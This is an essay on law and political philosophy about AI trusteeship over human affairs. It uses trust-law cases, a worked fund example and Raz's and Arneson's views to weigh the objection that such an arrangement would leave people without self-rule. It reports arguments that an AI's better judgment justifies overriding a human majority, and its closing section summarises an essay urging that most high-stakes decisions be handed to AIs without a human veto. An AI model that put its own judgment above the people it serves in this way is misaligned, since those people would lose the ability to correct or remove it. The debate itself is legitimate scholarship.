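# AI as Humanity's Trustee: The Objection That It Would Make People Wards Instead of Self-Governing

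## Trustees, agents and guardians, and what an AI trustee would be

In a trust, one party holds and manages property or power for the benefit of others, on legally binding terms. Families use trusts to pass on money, pension schemes use them to hold savings, and political writers have for centuries used them as a model of government. Some writers now propose that a very capable AI should act as trustee for human affairs at large, an arrangement called AI trusteeship. The AI would decide matters of common concern and owe loyalty and care to the people it decided for.

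One objection to AI trusteeship would apply even if the AI did the job well. Beneficiaries of a trust receive what someone else decides for them, so humanity under an AI trustee could be prosperous and safe but lack self-rule. A people rules itself when it has the final say over the matters it shares, in practice as well as on paper. The strength of the objection depends on what trustees may do without asking, and on how they differ from agents, guardians and directors, who also act for other people.

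### The parts of a trust and the trustee's duties

Sitkoff (2004), in *An Agency Costs Theory of Trust Law*, uses a simple case in which a settlor gives a trustee a portfolio of assets to manage for two beneficiaries. The settlor creates the trust and sets its terms, usually in a written document. The trustee legally owns the property and decides, within the terms, how to use it. The beneficiaries receive whatever the terms promise them, such as income or the use of a house. The property can be almost anything a person can own, and the terms may leave the trustee a little discretion or a great deal. In effect, the trust splits ownership by giving the trustee the work and the power to decide while the beneficiaries enjoy the property.

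A trustee may neglect what the settlor wanted or what the beneficiaries want. Because the settlor and the beneficiaries can want different things, correcting one failure may make the other worse. Sitkoff thinks that when they conflict, the law should favor the settlor, requiring the trustee to serve the beneficiaries' interests only as far as the settlor's original instructions allow. In Sitkoff's view, traditional trust law mostly does this. The beneficiaries normally never agreed to those instructions and were in no position to bargain over them.

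Under traditional doctrine, beneficiaries can sue to enforce a trust, but the settlor cannot, even while alive. Crawford (2026) argues in *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem* that the real purpose of the classical rule requiring every trust to have identifiable beneficiaries is to ensure that someone with a legal claim is watching the trustee.

A fiduciary is anyone who holds power over another person's interests and owes that person loyalty and care. Trustees are the fiduciaries with the strictest duties. *AI and trusteeship* (Brown, 2025) collects the English cases behind the four duties that matter most for what follows.

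Loyalty means the trustee must act for the beneficiaries and may not profit from the office or let a private interest conflict with it. In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a landlord refused to renew the lease of a market to a child beneficiary, and the trustee took the lease for himself. The court made him hand over the profits, and the judge admitted that this rule made the trustee the one person in the world who could not have the lease.

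Care means taking the precautions that an ordinary prudent person of business would take in their own affairs. Courts expect more of a trustee with special skill, such as a bank, so they would presumably expect a great deal of a very capable AI.

Impartiality means keeping an even hand between beneficiaries, and dividing the property by the right fractions does not always achieve this. In *Lloyds Bank v Duker* (1987), one beneficiary was entitled to 46/80ths of the shares in a company that owned a hotel worth about £3 million. Those shares would have given the beneficiary control of the company, so they were worth more than 46/80ths of the total value. The court therefore refused to let the trustees hand them over, and the shares went on sale on the open market.

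The duty to account, which no trust document can remove, requires the trustee to keep proper records and show them to beneficiaries who ask. But in *Re Londonderry's Settlement* (1964), the court confirmed that trustees need not disclose their reasons for a discretionary decision, so a beneficiary may find out where the money went without learning why.

### Who controls the office-holder

None of these duties obliges a trustee to do what the beneficiaries ask. An agent, by contrast, must follow all lawful instructions from the person they act for, who is called the principal. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of American common law that courts often follow, defines agency as arising when two people agree that one will act "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control". The principal can revoke the agent's authority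 at any time, even after promising not to, except in a few special cases such as a power that secures a debt.

Under the matching text for trusts, in an older Restatement, "a trustee, as such, is not subject to the control of the beneficiary". Greenleaf Trust, an American trust company, quotes this line to correct the common belief that trustees are the beneficiaries' agents. The beneficiary can compel the trustee to deal with the property for the beneficiary's benefit and according to the trust's terms, but the trustee makes the decisions within those terms.

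In *Defining agency and its scope*, DeMott (2015), who led the drafting of the agency Restatement, describes an agent as an extension of the principal. The principal can send new instructions in the middle of a task, and the agent must interpret them as the principal would wish at that moment. Some other fiduciaries, including trustees, are instead substitutes who act in the beneficiary's place and in the beneficiary's best interests.

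One of DeMott's cases shows that acting in a people's name does not make someone their agent. In 2013 the United States Supreme Court considered whether the sponsors of a Californian ballot initiative could defend it in court as agents of the state, after the state's elected officials had declined to defend it. The Court held that the sponsors were not agents because they "answer to no one", since nobody could instruct them or review what they did.

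An arrangement can give people some parts of control without the rest. The table shows who, in common-law countries, usually sets the terms, must be heard, can give binding instructions, can replace the office-holder, and can end the arrangement. Statutes and particular documents make many exceptions.

| | Trustee | Agent | Guardian | Company director | Elected representative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
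| Who sets the terms? | The settlor | The principal, with the agent's consent | Statute and the court | Company law and the company's own constitution | The constitution and electoral law |
| Who must be heard? | Nobody, unless the terms or a statute require it | The principal | The ward, so far as the ward can express a view | Shareholders, at meetings | Voters, at elections |
| Who can give binding instructions? | Nobody, unless the terms grant the power | The principal | The court | Ordinarily nobody, on business decisions | In most legislatures, nobody |
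| Who can replace the office-holder? | Whoever the terms name; otherwise a court | The principal | The court | Shareholders, by vote | Voters, at the next election |
| Who can end the arrangement? | A court, or in some cases all the beneficiaries together; otherwise it runs as the terms provide | Either side, at almost any time | The court; for a child, coming of age ends it | Shareholders, by a vote to wind up the company | Whoever can amend the constitution |

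The agent's column is the only one in which the person served can give orders. Directors are perhaps the surprising case, since people often call them the shareholders' agents. Economists use the word that way, for anyone whose decisions affect another person's wealth. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes the introduction to the agency Restatement, according to which shareholders and directors do not stand in a relation of "true agency". Shareholders who dislike a decision can vote the directors out but cannot ordinarily make the decision themselves. Elected representatives look much the same in the table, and political theorists have long disputed whether they are trustees of the people in any stricter sense.

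The boundary between trustee and agent can also shift. Frankel's encyclopedia entry, *fiduciary duties*, bases the distinction on control. The relationship is called a trust if the people served cannot direct the fiduciary's work, and an agency if they can. In a doubtful case, a court may look at how much control the person served actually exercises. The Restatement uses the term "agent-trustee" for a trustee whom the settlor or some of the beneficiaries control. Calling an arrangement a "trust" in a document therefore doesn't answer the five questions, and anyone judging a proposal for an AI trustee would need to ask all of them.

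### Beneficiaries who are not wards

A ward is a person whom the law treats as unable to decide for themselves, such as a young child or an adult whom a court has found to lack capacity. Many trusts exist to look after such people, but the definition of a trust does not require beneficiaries to be wards, and competent adults are often beneficiaries.

In an example from Greenleaf Trust, Taylor creates a trust for her parents, her brother and their descendants, and names her friend Travis as trustee. The property includes a vacation home that the whole family may use. Travis hires an architect to redesign the deck, under a contract that sends disputes to private arbitration. The brother later falls from the deck because its railing was badly designed. To claim under the contract, he would have to go to arbitration, although he never signed anything and may not have known about the clause. He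 can also sue Travis in court for choosing the architect carelessly.

No court has found the brother incompetent. He runs his own life, signs his own contracts and votes. He is a beneficiary because his sister was generous, and he has no say over the deck because she gave that say to Travis. So it would be a mistake to reject AI trusteeship on the ground that it must declare everyone incompetent. The brother's case suggests a different basis for the objection, which is that another person's choices bind him on the matters the trust covers, and he has a remedy only when those choices are made badly or disloyally. If Travis had carefully chosen a sound deck that the brother merely disliked, the brother would have no claim.

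How much this should trouble anyone surely depends on how much the trust covers. Frankel contrasts fiduciary relations with what she calls status relations, such as parent and child. In a status relation, one side has a partial or full monopoly over what the other needs, and the law, much more than the parties, determines who enters and leaves. Someone usually relies on a fiduciary for a single service, can often choose among several providers, and can negotiate the terms. Taylor's brother did not negotiate the terms, but he depends on Travis for little more than a holiday home.

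### An AI in the trustee's place

In an AI trusteeship, the AI would clearly be the trustee and the people, including children and perhaps later generations, would be the beneficiaries. The property might be a public fund or, in more ambitious versions, powers that governments now hold, such as the power to tax or to license. A charter of some kind would set the terms.

The settlor is harder to identify. A legislature, a constitutional convention, a government acting alone or the company that built the AI could each write the charter. The choice matters because trust law tends to rank the settlor's instructions above what beneficiaries later want. A people might be both settlor and beneficiary, like a person who puts savings in trust for their own old age. Even then, people born after the charter was written would only be beneficiaries.

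By Frankel's criteria, an AI trusteeship of common affairs would also be closer to a status relation than most trusteeships are. Each matter would have only one trustee, so a resident who disliked how it ran the water supply, for example, could hardly switch to another. People born into the arrangement would not have chosen to enter it.

Most of the current writing on AI and fiduciary duty deals with a smaller relationship, between a single user and an assistant or the company behind it. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) argues that developers owe each user individually loyalty, care, good faith and candour, because they control systems that users come to rely on and cannot inspect. *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (Marks) likewise puts responsibility on whoever deploys the system. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) gives designers a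 procedure for identifying whom the system serves, working out their best interests, and then building for loyalty and care.

Kolt uses agency law to examine how "AI agents", the industry's term for systems that plan and carry out complex tasks with little human involvement, may fail the people who use them. In the running example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. It is unclear what the user has authorized, when the agent should come back for consent, and whether it may hand work to other systems. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies will work for AI agents, because pay does not motivate software as it does an employee, and monitoring is difficult when a system works very fast or takes steps its user cannot follow. Those doubts apply at least as strongly to an AI trustee.

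The setting is otherwise quite different. Kolt's user gives an instruction and can give another. Lange's user can close the account, although Lange points out that leaving does little against harms already built into the system. Most importantly, each theory can start from one person's interests. Lange explicitly leaves cases where users' interests conflict for later work. Matters of common concern nearly always involve such conflicts, so a theory of AI trusteeship has to start from those cases.

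### Whether an AI can be a trustee in law

Lawyers disagree about whether an AI could serve as a trustee. Reyes (2024), in *Trust Law and AI*, argues that an AI should be able to serve as an acceptable trustee of an express trust, meaning one that a settlor creates deliberately. He rejects the suggestion that AI is unsuited to trusts that give the trustee wide discretion. According to Brown's summary, he expects an AI to cost less and be more consistent than human trustees, and he would appoint human "protectors" to assist it.

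*Artificial Fiduciaries* (Li, 2024) makes a related case about company boards. Because truly independent directors are hard to find, Li proposes AI directors that would owe duties of care and loyalty and work beside human colleagues. One objection is that a machine cannot feel what a fiduciary ought to feel. Li answers with law professor Eugene Volokh's remark about judges that society needs compassionate judgment more than compassionate people making it. On this view, the test is whether the AI achieves the purposes for which the law created the role.

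Brown, writing for trust lawyers, replies that AI can do only administrative work for a trustee, and gives three arguments. First, an AI lacks legal personality, the capacity to own property, owe duties and answer for breaching them. Trustees may delegate some functions, but English law assumes that the delegate is also a legal person, so they cannot delegate their discretion to an AI. Second, Brown goes through the duties one at a time and finds that each involves some decision that needs human judgment, such as refusing the highest offer for a property because the bidder may not be able to pay. Third, Brown regards conscience as built into trust law, however advanced AI becomes.

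The point about personality is correct under current law. Rhee, in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*, treats legal personhood as a precondition for an AI manager of a firm, and according to a comment in the agency Restatement, quoted by Kolt, a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent. But the comment includes the words "at present", and a legislature could grant AIs personality by statute, as legislatures did for companies. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) gives a reason to hesitate over that comparison, because a company's decisions are ultimately made by people and an AI's would not be.

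Brown's argument from judgment seems the weakest of the three. *Duker* was decided on the point that a controlling stake is worth more than its proportional share of the company. That point is standard in company valuation, and it is hard to see why a capable system could not apply it. Conscience is different because no test of skill is relevant to it. Here Brown and Li have a real disagreement about what trusteeship is for. Someone who cares only about how well the beneficiaries fare will side with Li, while someone who thinks they are owed a person who can be ashamed of failing them will side with Brown. In practice the two positions are closer, because Li also wants a human in the loop.

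The outcome of this dispute matters less for self-rule than one might expect. If Brown is right, a company could still be the trustee on paper while its staff approved whatever an AI recommended. If Reyes is right, the AI is an acceptable trustee, and the people it serves still have the rights of beneficiaries.

### The fund, the clinic and the hospital

In a simple example for comparing arrangements, an AI holds a fund that yields 1,000 units a year for 100 adults and 20 children. The terms direct the AI to spend the yield for the benefit of all 120 and do not mention votes or instructions. This year the yield will pay for only one of two proposals. Sixty of the adults want a clinic, and the other forty want a research hospital. The AI has studied both and judges the hospital better for the group as a whole.

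Suppose first that the AI is a plain trustee, with no special provisions in its terms and a legal system that lets it hold the office. It may build the hospital. A careful trustee might well treat the wish of the sixty as evidence about what would benefit them, but that wish is not binding. The AI's duties forbid it to choose the hospital because its developer would profit from the research, to decide carelessly, or to ignore the interests of the 20 children because no adult speaks for them. It must show anyone who asks how it spent the 1,000 units, but under the rule in *Re Londonderry's Settlement* it could keep its reasons for preferring the hospital to itself. If it has done all this properly, a court asked to stop the hospital would have no breach of trust to correct, whatever the size of the majority.

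Now suppose that the 100 adults own the fund together and appoint the AI as their agent. The Restatement allows two or more people to be coprincipals of one agent. The agent must follow its principals' lawful instructions, but some give it instructions for a clinic and others for a hospital, and it cannot carry out both. It also cannot choose the one it thinks is better, because it has authority to do only what it reasonably believes its principals want, and they don't want the same thing.

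The group therefore needs a way to produce a single instruction before the agent can act. The adults might agree in advance to let a majority or a committee decide, or they might form an association that becomes the principal and decides by its own rules. Agency law will enforce the result, but it does not supply the rule, and different rules can give different answers. If the rule required two-thirds, the sixty would fall short and the money would stay unspent. The children are a further difficulty, because a person can act as principal only as far as they would have the capacity to act in person, and a small child has hardly any. Somebody else would have to speak for the children, or the agent would be serving only the adults.

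If the adults settle on majority rule, the instruction is to build the clinic. An agent with evidence in favour of the hospital has a duty to make reasonable efforts to tell its principals the material facts, and some of the sixty might change their minds. If they do not, the agent must still build the clinic.

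## The objection, premise by premise

In the fund example, an AI trustee may build the hospital against the wishes of a majority that an AI agent would have to obey. The objection to AI trusteeship extends this difference to everything a people decides together. It has three premises:

1. Within the terms of a trust, the trustee decides, and the beneficiaries cannot direct the decision.
2. An AI trustee's remit would cover matters that a people decides in common.
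3. A people governs itself only if it has the final say on such matters.

So a people under AI trusteeship does not govern itself. The stronger charge, that its members would be wards, needs a further premise:

4. Placing competent adults under decisions that they can neither direct nor end treats them as incapable.

The argument for the first conclusion has a gap, because premise 1 is about directing decisions and premise 3 is about having the final say. A people that could not tell its trustee what to build, but could dismiss the trustee next month or rewrite its terms, would arguably still have the final say. The argument also needs the premise that the beneficiaries cannot change the terms, replace the trustee or end the trust. This is true of some trusts but not others, and much of the disagreement about AI trusteeship is about this premise.

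### Two English cases on what a trustee may refuse

Premise 1 has good legal support. In *In Re Brockbank* (1948), a trust needed a new trustee. The beneficiaries, all adults of full capacity, agreed on a candidate and asked the remaining trustee to appoint that person. The trustee chose someone else. The beneficiaries' side argued that a trustee must comply when all the beneficiaries agree. Mr Justice Vaisey refused to interfere. He reasoned that the trust deed had given the trustee a discretion, and that a discretion ceases to exist once it becomes "one of which the exercise can be dictated by others".

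These beneficiaries could not direct the trustee, even though they were in a much stronger position than the sixty adults who want a clinic. They were unanimous, and there were no children among them whose interests he had to protect.

Parliament later changed part of this through section 19 of the *Trusts of Land and Appointment of Trustees Act 1996*, which provides for the appointment and retirement of trustees at the beneficiaries' request, but only if all the beneficiaries join in and have full legal capacity. A model answer for law students from Oxford University Press describes a trust in which one beneficiary lacks capacity, and concludes that the others are still in much the same position as the beneficiaries in *Brockbank*. A population always includes children, so such a rule would never help a people under an AI trustee unless somebody could act for the children. The Scottish Law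 Commission provisionally opposed bringing such a power to Scotland, partly because beneficiaries could appoint enough new trustees to outvote the existing ones, which might inhibit impartial administration.

Section 19 concerns only who the trustee is, and it does not let beneficiaries dictate how a trustee uses other discretions. The Manitoba Law Reform Commission notes that trustees are always free to accept the beneficiaries' collective directions. Beneficiaries may then get what they want for years, but only because the trustee keeps agreeing.

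The other case, the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Re Londonderry's Settlement* (1964), concerns trustees' reasons. Thirty years earlier, the seventh Marquess of Londonderry had set up a trust of colliery shares for a class of his descendants, by then 22 people. The trustees could choose which of them received money and how much, subject to the consent of another body, the "appointors". When the trustees decided to distribute the remaining capital, the Marquess's daughter, Lady Helen Walsh, thought her share too small. The trustees considered her request for more and declined it. Her solicitor then demanded papers that included the minutes of their meetings and their correspondence. The trustees handed over the accounts and the documents recording who was to get what, but kept the rest.

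The first judge ordered disclosure, but the Court of Appeal reversed the order. Lord Justice Harman thought nobody could be expected to become a trustee if beneficiaries could question trustees' motives. Lord Justice Danckwerts thought the trustees' role was confidential and feared that disclosure would cause family trouble out of all proportion to any benefit. Lord Justice Salmon reasoned that the settlement had given the choice to the trustees, not the courts, so their reasons were "immaterial" as long as they acted in good faith.

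The ruling has limits. A beneficiary who sues the trustees for bad faith can obtain relevant documents, and the trustees had to show Lady Helen any legal advice about how they were entitled to use their powers. If trustees volunteer reasons, a court may examine whether they are sound, which gives a cautious trustee a motive to say nothing. According to the judgment in *Breakspear & Ors v Ackland & Anor*, a 2003 decision partly conflicts with remarks in *Londonderry*. The rule about reasons has survived, and Brown cites it as current law.

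The exception for bad faith offers limited help, because someone who cannot see the reasons will often be unable to tell an honest mistake from a dishonest choice. However, the judges' grounds for secrecy mostly apply poorly to an AI. An AI doesn't need a promise that it won't face awkward questions before it will take office. Some information about other beneficiaries would have to stay private, but a charter could otherwise require the AI to publish its reasons with few drawbacks. The sixty adults would then know why they were getting a hospital, but they would still get it whether or not they agreed.

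Premise 1 is therefore correct about the ordinary rule in English law, which applies unless the terms of the trust provide otherwise.

### Control, standing and the ability to decide

People who object to living under a trustee may mean that they lack control, that someone regards them as inferiors, or that they are losing the ability to decide. Each of these complaints can be justified when the other two are not, and each needs a different answer.

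The complaint about control concerns who holds which powers. The sixty adults can make it on the day the AI chooses the hospital, and they can still make it if the hospital turns out to be excellent. Politeness and full explanations do not answer it either. Only a power to instruct the trustee, replace it or end the trust would answer it.

The complaint about inferiority depends much more on why the arrangement exists. Taylor's brother, who has no say over the deck of the holiday home, has no reason to feel slighted, since his sister gave the job to her friend. Lady Helen had a little more reason to feel slighted. Lord Justice Salmon observed that disappointed beneficiaries often persuade themselves that they have a real grievance. Still, none of the court's grounds depended on her inability to understand the trustees' reasons.

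Jersey's Royal Court came closer to treating a competent adult as a ward. According to HSF Kramer's *When not to tell a beneficiary* (2017), it confirmed that a trustee with sufficient reasons may withhold information from a beneficiary about his own rights under the trust, even if he has full capacity. A person who does not know that he has a right cannot decide whether to use it. Whether withholding the information is insulting presumably depends on the trustee's reasons.

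Jackson (2024), in *Public and Private Fiduciaries*, thinks the problem is built into private trusts because they benefit people in an "indirect and paternalistic way". The beneficiaries gain only because the settlor wished it and supplied the means. A trustee may sometimes have to ask them what they need, but uses the answer to carry out the settlor's purposes. Jackson compares this to rich benefactors funding poorhouses without polling the poor.

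To answer the complaint about inferiority, defenders of a trust would need to justify it in a way that competent adults could accept without conceding that they are incompetent. Saving everyone's time might be such a justification. Giving people control over the AI might not be enough. If a charter let people overrule the AI by a vote but opened by declaring them unfit to manage their own affairs, they could still reasonably resent it.

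The complaint about lost ability is a prediction about what happens over years, and it can come true even where people have complete control. The hundred adults might appoint the AI as their agent, approve its recommendation every year, and find after twenty years that none of them can read the accounts. Answering this complaint would take evidence that people keep the relevant skills, or institutions that make them practise. The problem would hardly arise with a trustee that served for only one year, although the complaint about control would apply from the first day.

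Premise 4 conflates control with inferiority, and the case of Taylor's brother shows that it is false as stated. The holiday home was Taylor's, so she could give it on whatever terms she liked. It would be different if Travis had taken charge of the brother's own house, and a people's common affairs are more like that house. So the premise should at least be restricted to matters that were already people's own to decide.

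Even then, the objection needs a claim about motive. A conqueror who seizes a city's taxes because he wants the money wrongs the inhabitants without supposing that they are incapable. Subjects become wards when power over them is justified by the claim that they would decide badly for themselves. The case for AI trusteeship relies on the AI's superior ability, so the objection has some force against it. But people can be less able than an AI without being incapable. Courts appoint guardians for adults who fall below some threshold of capacity, and an adult does not fall below it because someone else is much cleverer.

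### A pension, a central bank and an inheritance

Premises 2 and 3 are harder to assess in the abstract, and three familiar arrangements help.

The first example is an employee whose workplace pension is run by trustees. They choose the investments, and she cannot overrule them or, usually, withdraw the money before a certain age. She has given up some control over her savings, but her people's self-rule is intact, because her pension is not something they decide in common. Premise 2 therefore does not apply, though it might start to if the fund grew large enough. A single fund holding nearly every adult's savings would influence which industries expanded and which towns declined, and those are common matters even if each saver's account is private.

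An independent central bank is a more serious test, since interest rates are a common matter and voters cannot set them. If premise 3 requires a people to make the final decision on every such matter itself, countries with independent central banks do not fully govern themselves, a conclusion some critics of central banks would accept. More plausibly, the premise allows a people to have the final say indirectly, by controlling the terms on which someone else decides. In Britain, the government sets the inflation target, the Bank of England chooses the interest rate, and Parliament can change the whole arrangement by an ordinary statute.

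Jackson, who mostly opposes applying private trust law to politics, makes an exception that supports this reading. She suggests that an American administrative agency carrying out a statute is rather like a trustee carrying out a settlor's terms, and that the agency expands what Congress can do without usurping its power. The comparison works less well where the terms are hard to change. The European Central Bank's mandate is in a treaty that member states can amend only unanimously, so a majority in any one state has much less of a final say than a majority in Britain.

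The third case is an adult whose parent left her money in trust until she is 30. In England she may not have to wait. *The nature of Saunders v Vautier applications* (Wilde, 2023) describes the 1841 case behind this rule. A will left East India Company stock in trust for a child until he was 25. At 21, then the age of majority, he asked for all of it, and the court ordered the trustees to hand it over. One judge later explained that such a beneficiary could sell his interest anyway, so making him wait would only force him to raise money at a disadvantage.

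A settlor cannot exclude this power simply by forbidding its use, but can prevent it from arising by limiting what the beneficiary owns. If the trust gives the money to a cousin if the daughter dies before 30, the daughter is not yet entitled to all of it and cannot claim it alone. Jackson notes that American courts let beneficiaries end a trust early only in extraordinary circumstances.

Suppose the daughter is 28 and has to wait for the money. Her parent may well have thought 28 too young to handle it, so on this one matter she has something like a ward's complaint. But she votes on the same terms as everyone else, and the trust will end on a known date. Her case separates the objection's two conclusions, because it shows that someone can be under a paternalistic trust and still belong to a people that governs itself.

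### How wide the remit is, and who can change it

Trusteeship over a limited matter is therefore compatible with self-rule. Communities have often chosen it, and a trust can be a way for a group to run its own affairs. Jackson says that early modern English communities with no official standing used trusts in this way, and that later public trusts paved roads and lit streets. In New Zealand, according to the NZ Law Commission's *Review of the Law of Trusts* (2013), Māori use trusts to hold land and to govern settlements of claims under the Treaty of Waitangi.

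The difficulty grows with the scope of the trustee's authority. Jackson contrasts the state with the company, whose purpose "can be almost anything, but it cannot be everything". A state's authority is comprehensive, and its subjects cannot leave it as easily as shareholders can sell their shares. An AI trustee with the powers of a state would leave people very little to decide outside the trust.

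Who can change the terms matters at least as much. Suppose the hundred adults can amend the AI's charter by majority vote every January. The AI may build a hospital this year against the wishes of the sixty, but in January they can vote to make it build a clinic next. Now suppose only the AI's developer can amend the charter. The fund is the same size and the AI is just as careful, but the adults have permanently lost the final say over the 1,000 units.

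Width and changeability also affect each other. If the AI's remit includes the electoral roll, the courts that hear disputes about the charter, or the news that voters rely on, the January vote depends on how the AI uses its discretion. A trustee with only those powers would have a fairly narrow remit by budget or staff, but it could threaten self-rule more than one that ran every hospital in the country. Several narrow trusts could together create the same problem if nobody assessed their combined powers.

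Premise 3 should therefore say that a people governs itself only if it has, and can actually use, a procedure of its own for settling who decides common matters and on what terms. The premise must mention a procedure because a people does not have a single will that can simply be obeyed. Jackson warns that pretending it does invites judges and demagogues to announce what the people want. With this change, the objection is strong against an AI trusteeship that is wide and hard to change, but weak against a narrow one that people can revoke.

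### Where the replies attack

The simplest reply is to include few or no common matters in the AI's remit. This challenges premise 2 but makes the proposal much less ambitious.

Someone who argues from the AI's better judgment can accept premises 1 and 2 and then reply in one of two ways. They can say that self-rule matters less than good decisions, which accepts the first conclusion but denies its importance. Or they can reject premise 4 by arguing that deferring to a better judge does not treat anyone as incapable.

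A duty to consult beneficiaries is aimed at premise 1, but the trustee still makes the decision. A power to instruct the trustee would make premise 1 false of that trust, and a power to replace the trustee or end the trust would give beneficiaries the final say that premise 3 requires. Any of these powers would also weaken premise 4.

Defenders of government as a trust created by the people say that the people keep the final say because they create the trust and can revoke it. They can add that voters cannot give most elected representatives binding instructions either, so the argument in its original form would imply that almost no people governs itself. This reply relies on the difference between directing decisions and having the final say.

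Defenders who rely on legal duties concede that people cannot direct the trustee. They argue that a trustee does not dominate people if courts can restrain it, because it then does not have power over them at will. This mainly answers premise 4, and it depends on whether people and courts can enforce duties against a trustee far more capable than they are.

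## Whether better judgment gives a trustee the right to decide

Suppose the AI that runs the fund is right that the hospital would add a total of 300 healthy years to the lives of the 120 people, and the clinic only 100. If everyone gains equally, each person would get two and a half healthy years from the hospital, or ten months from the clinic. The sixty adults who want the clinic are then mistaken about which would do them more good.

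A defender of the trustee can argue that if the sixty want the final say so that they can be healthier, using it will defeat that purpose. It will also harm the other forty adults and the twenty children, who have no vote. If a choice of this size comes up every year for ten years and the majority gets it wrong each time, the group loses 2,000 healthy years. The defender can grant that the sixty are better informed than most electorates and still hold that the AI would serve them better than they would serve themselves.

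### Following someone else on your own reasons

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority seems to support this defence. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. His answer, the "service conception", is that authority is justified when it helps people do what they already have reason to do. Kirby (2017) breaks this account into steps in *The Service Conception*.

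An authority in Raz's sense has a right to rule, so its commands create duties. A duty combines a reason to do as directed with a reason not to act on at least some of the reasons for doing otherwise. In a passage Himma quotes in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, Raz writes that a decision of this kind is "meant to replace the reasons on which it depends". Taking a quarrel to an arbitrator is pointless if each side still acts on its own view of the merits after the ruling.

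A command has this force only under three conditions:

1. People would act better on the reasons they already have by trying to follow the authority than by not doing so. Raz calls this the normal justification thesis.
2. The matter is one where getting it right is more important than deciding for oneself. This is the independence condition.
3. The authority bases its commands on its own assessment of those same reasons. This is the dependence thesis.

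A food regulator's authority is easy to justify. Shoppers have a reason to avoid contaminated milk, cannot test it themselves, and do better by obeying a ban than by relying on smell. Hardly anyone thinks it important to decide for themselves whether milk is safe.

The AI trustee meets the third condition if it does its job, since its terms direct it to act for the benefit of the 120. It meets the first if the gains are spread evenly. But Raz's test applies to each person separately, and the total gain doesn't show who benefits. If all 300 years went to the forty adults who wanted the hospital, the sixty would no longer have a health reason to follow the AI. They might still have reasons of fairness or generosity, but the AI would have to be right about those reasons too.

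The independence condition protects what Raz calls autonomy, meaning people's ability to shape their own lives through the projects and relationships they choose. A person should not marry on an official's orders, even if the official is an excellent matchmaker. Choosing a hospital looks much more like the milk example, though less so if the real choice is between becoming a research town and keeping a small place where patients know their nurse. However, Raz wrote the condition with individuals in mind, and in a group of a hundred adults, each already has to live with what the other ninety-nine decide. Someone defending self-rule therefore needs a further argument that a people can also have this kind of autonomy.

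So far, the service conception mostly supports the trustee's defender. But in his 2006 article Raz added that "to exist authorities must be knowable", meaning that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority meets the conditions. He thought this preserved their self-reliance, because they use their own judgment in deciding to defer. On this reading, an AI has no authority over the sixty if nobody can check its reliability, even if it is right about the hospital. The sixty wouldn't need to understand its medical statistics, and a long record audited by outsiders might be enough. But they would need to keep judging whether the AI still qualified, and that judgment would be of little use if they could do nothing when they found that it didn't.

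Kirby finds Raz inconsistent here. Raz also wanted to allow governments to promote a true view of the good life, and Kirby argues that this works only if subjects don't have to believe the authority is legitimate. Without that requirement, an AI could have authority over people who had no idea whether it was any good. Anyone who cites Raz in favour of AI trusteeship should say whether their version includes this requirement.

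### Power judged by its results

Instrumentalists about democracy think political power should go wherever it produces the best results, judged impartially. Arneson (2004), in *Democracy is not intrinsically just*, holds that a person has a right to political power only so far as giving it to them produces the best consequences overall. In Arneson's view, ordinary citizens are no more entitled to power by birth than nobles are.

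Arneson (2019), in *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes*, imagines five strangers stuck high on a mountain who must rope themselves together to get down. Three are experienced climbers and two are novices. The novices propose that all five have an equal vote, since the route affects all of them equally. The three refuse, and force the novices to accept their decisions. Arneson sides with the three, and says he would still do so if a bad route meant only broken bones or a night in the cold, or if the mountain were so tall that the descent took a lifetime. He denies that this is paternalism, because the three restrict the novices to keep their votes from endangering the other people on the rope. In the fund example, the decisions of the sixty likewise affect the forty adults and the 20 children.

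But Arneson also denies that experts have a right to rule. Competence matters only if giving power to the competent leads to better results once side effects are counted. Voting may make people more public-spirited and more willing to cooperate, so a democracy could have worse laws than a government of experts and still give people better lives. Arneson supports democracy on these grounds.

For Arneson, then, comparing 300 healthy years with 100 is not enough to settle who should decide. If losing the choice made the residents stop looking after one another, and the harm from this outweighed the 200 extra healthy years, the adults should decide. Otherwise the AI should, and this would not violate any right of the sixty.

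Some of democracy's good results may not be reasons to reject an AI trustee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the economist Amartya Sen's finding that no substantial famine has occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. Sen explains this by saying that politicians who face elections have an incentive to respond to the poor. An AI that reliably cared about the poor would not need that incentive. But elections also let people remove a ruler who has stopped caring, and it is hard to be sure in advance that they will never need to.

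### The case for handing off

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) takes this way of thinking much further, arguing that people should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect on moral questions and change their values when they find good arguments. Such AIs could be more virtuous than people, far more intelligent, and fast enough to deal with very rapid technological change. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, who wrote the essay as a personal guest post while visiting the research organisation Forethought.

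One condition of the proposal is that there should be strong evidence that the AIs are not secretly pursuing other goals. They should also be good at philosophy, have stable preferences, and be unwilling to make their present values permanent. They should be intelligent enough for the decisions they take over and have a record of good decisions in lower-stakes work, such as running a company. For a while, people would make the big decisions in consultation with the AIs.

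Bentham's Bulldog opposes making that last stage permanent. If an amateur could veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves, Carlsen would play worse. Consultation would also tend to fail where it was most needed, because people ignore the advice they most dislike. This describes the sixty adults well, since they have presumably heard the AI's case for the hospital and still want the clinic.

The essay gives several replies to the charge that handing power to AIs would disenfranchise people. People could keep control of the solar system while AIs decided how to use the rest of the universe's resources. Democratic participation may be valuable only for its results, and voters already hand power to representatives. Most future minds will probably be digital, and human rule might neglect or disenfranchise nearly all of them. If AIs are more likely to consider those minds' interests, Bentham's Bulldog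 expects billions of beings to benefit for each person who loses a say.

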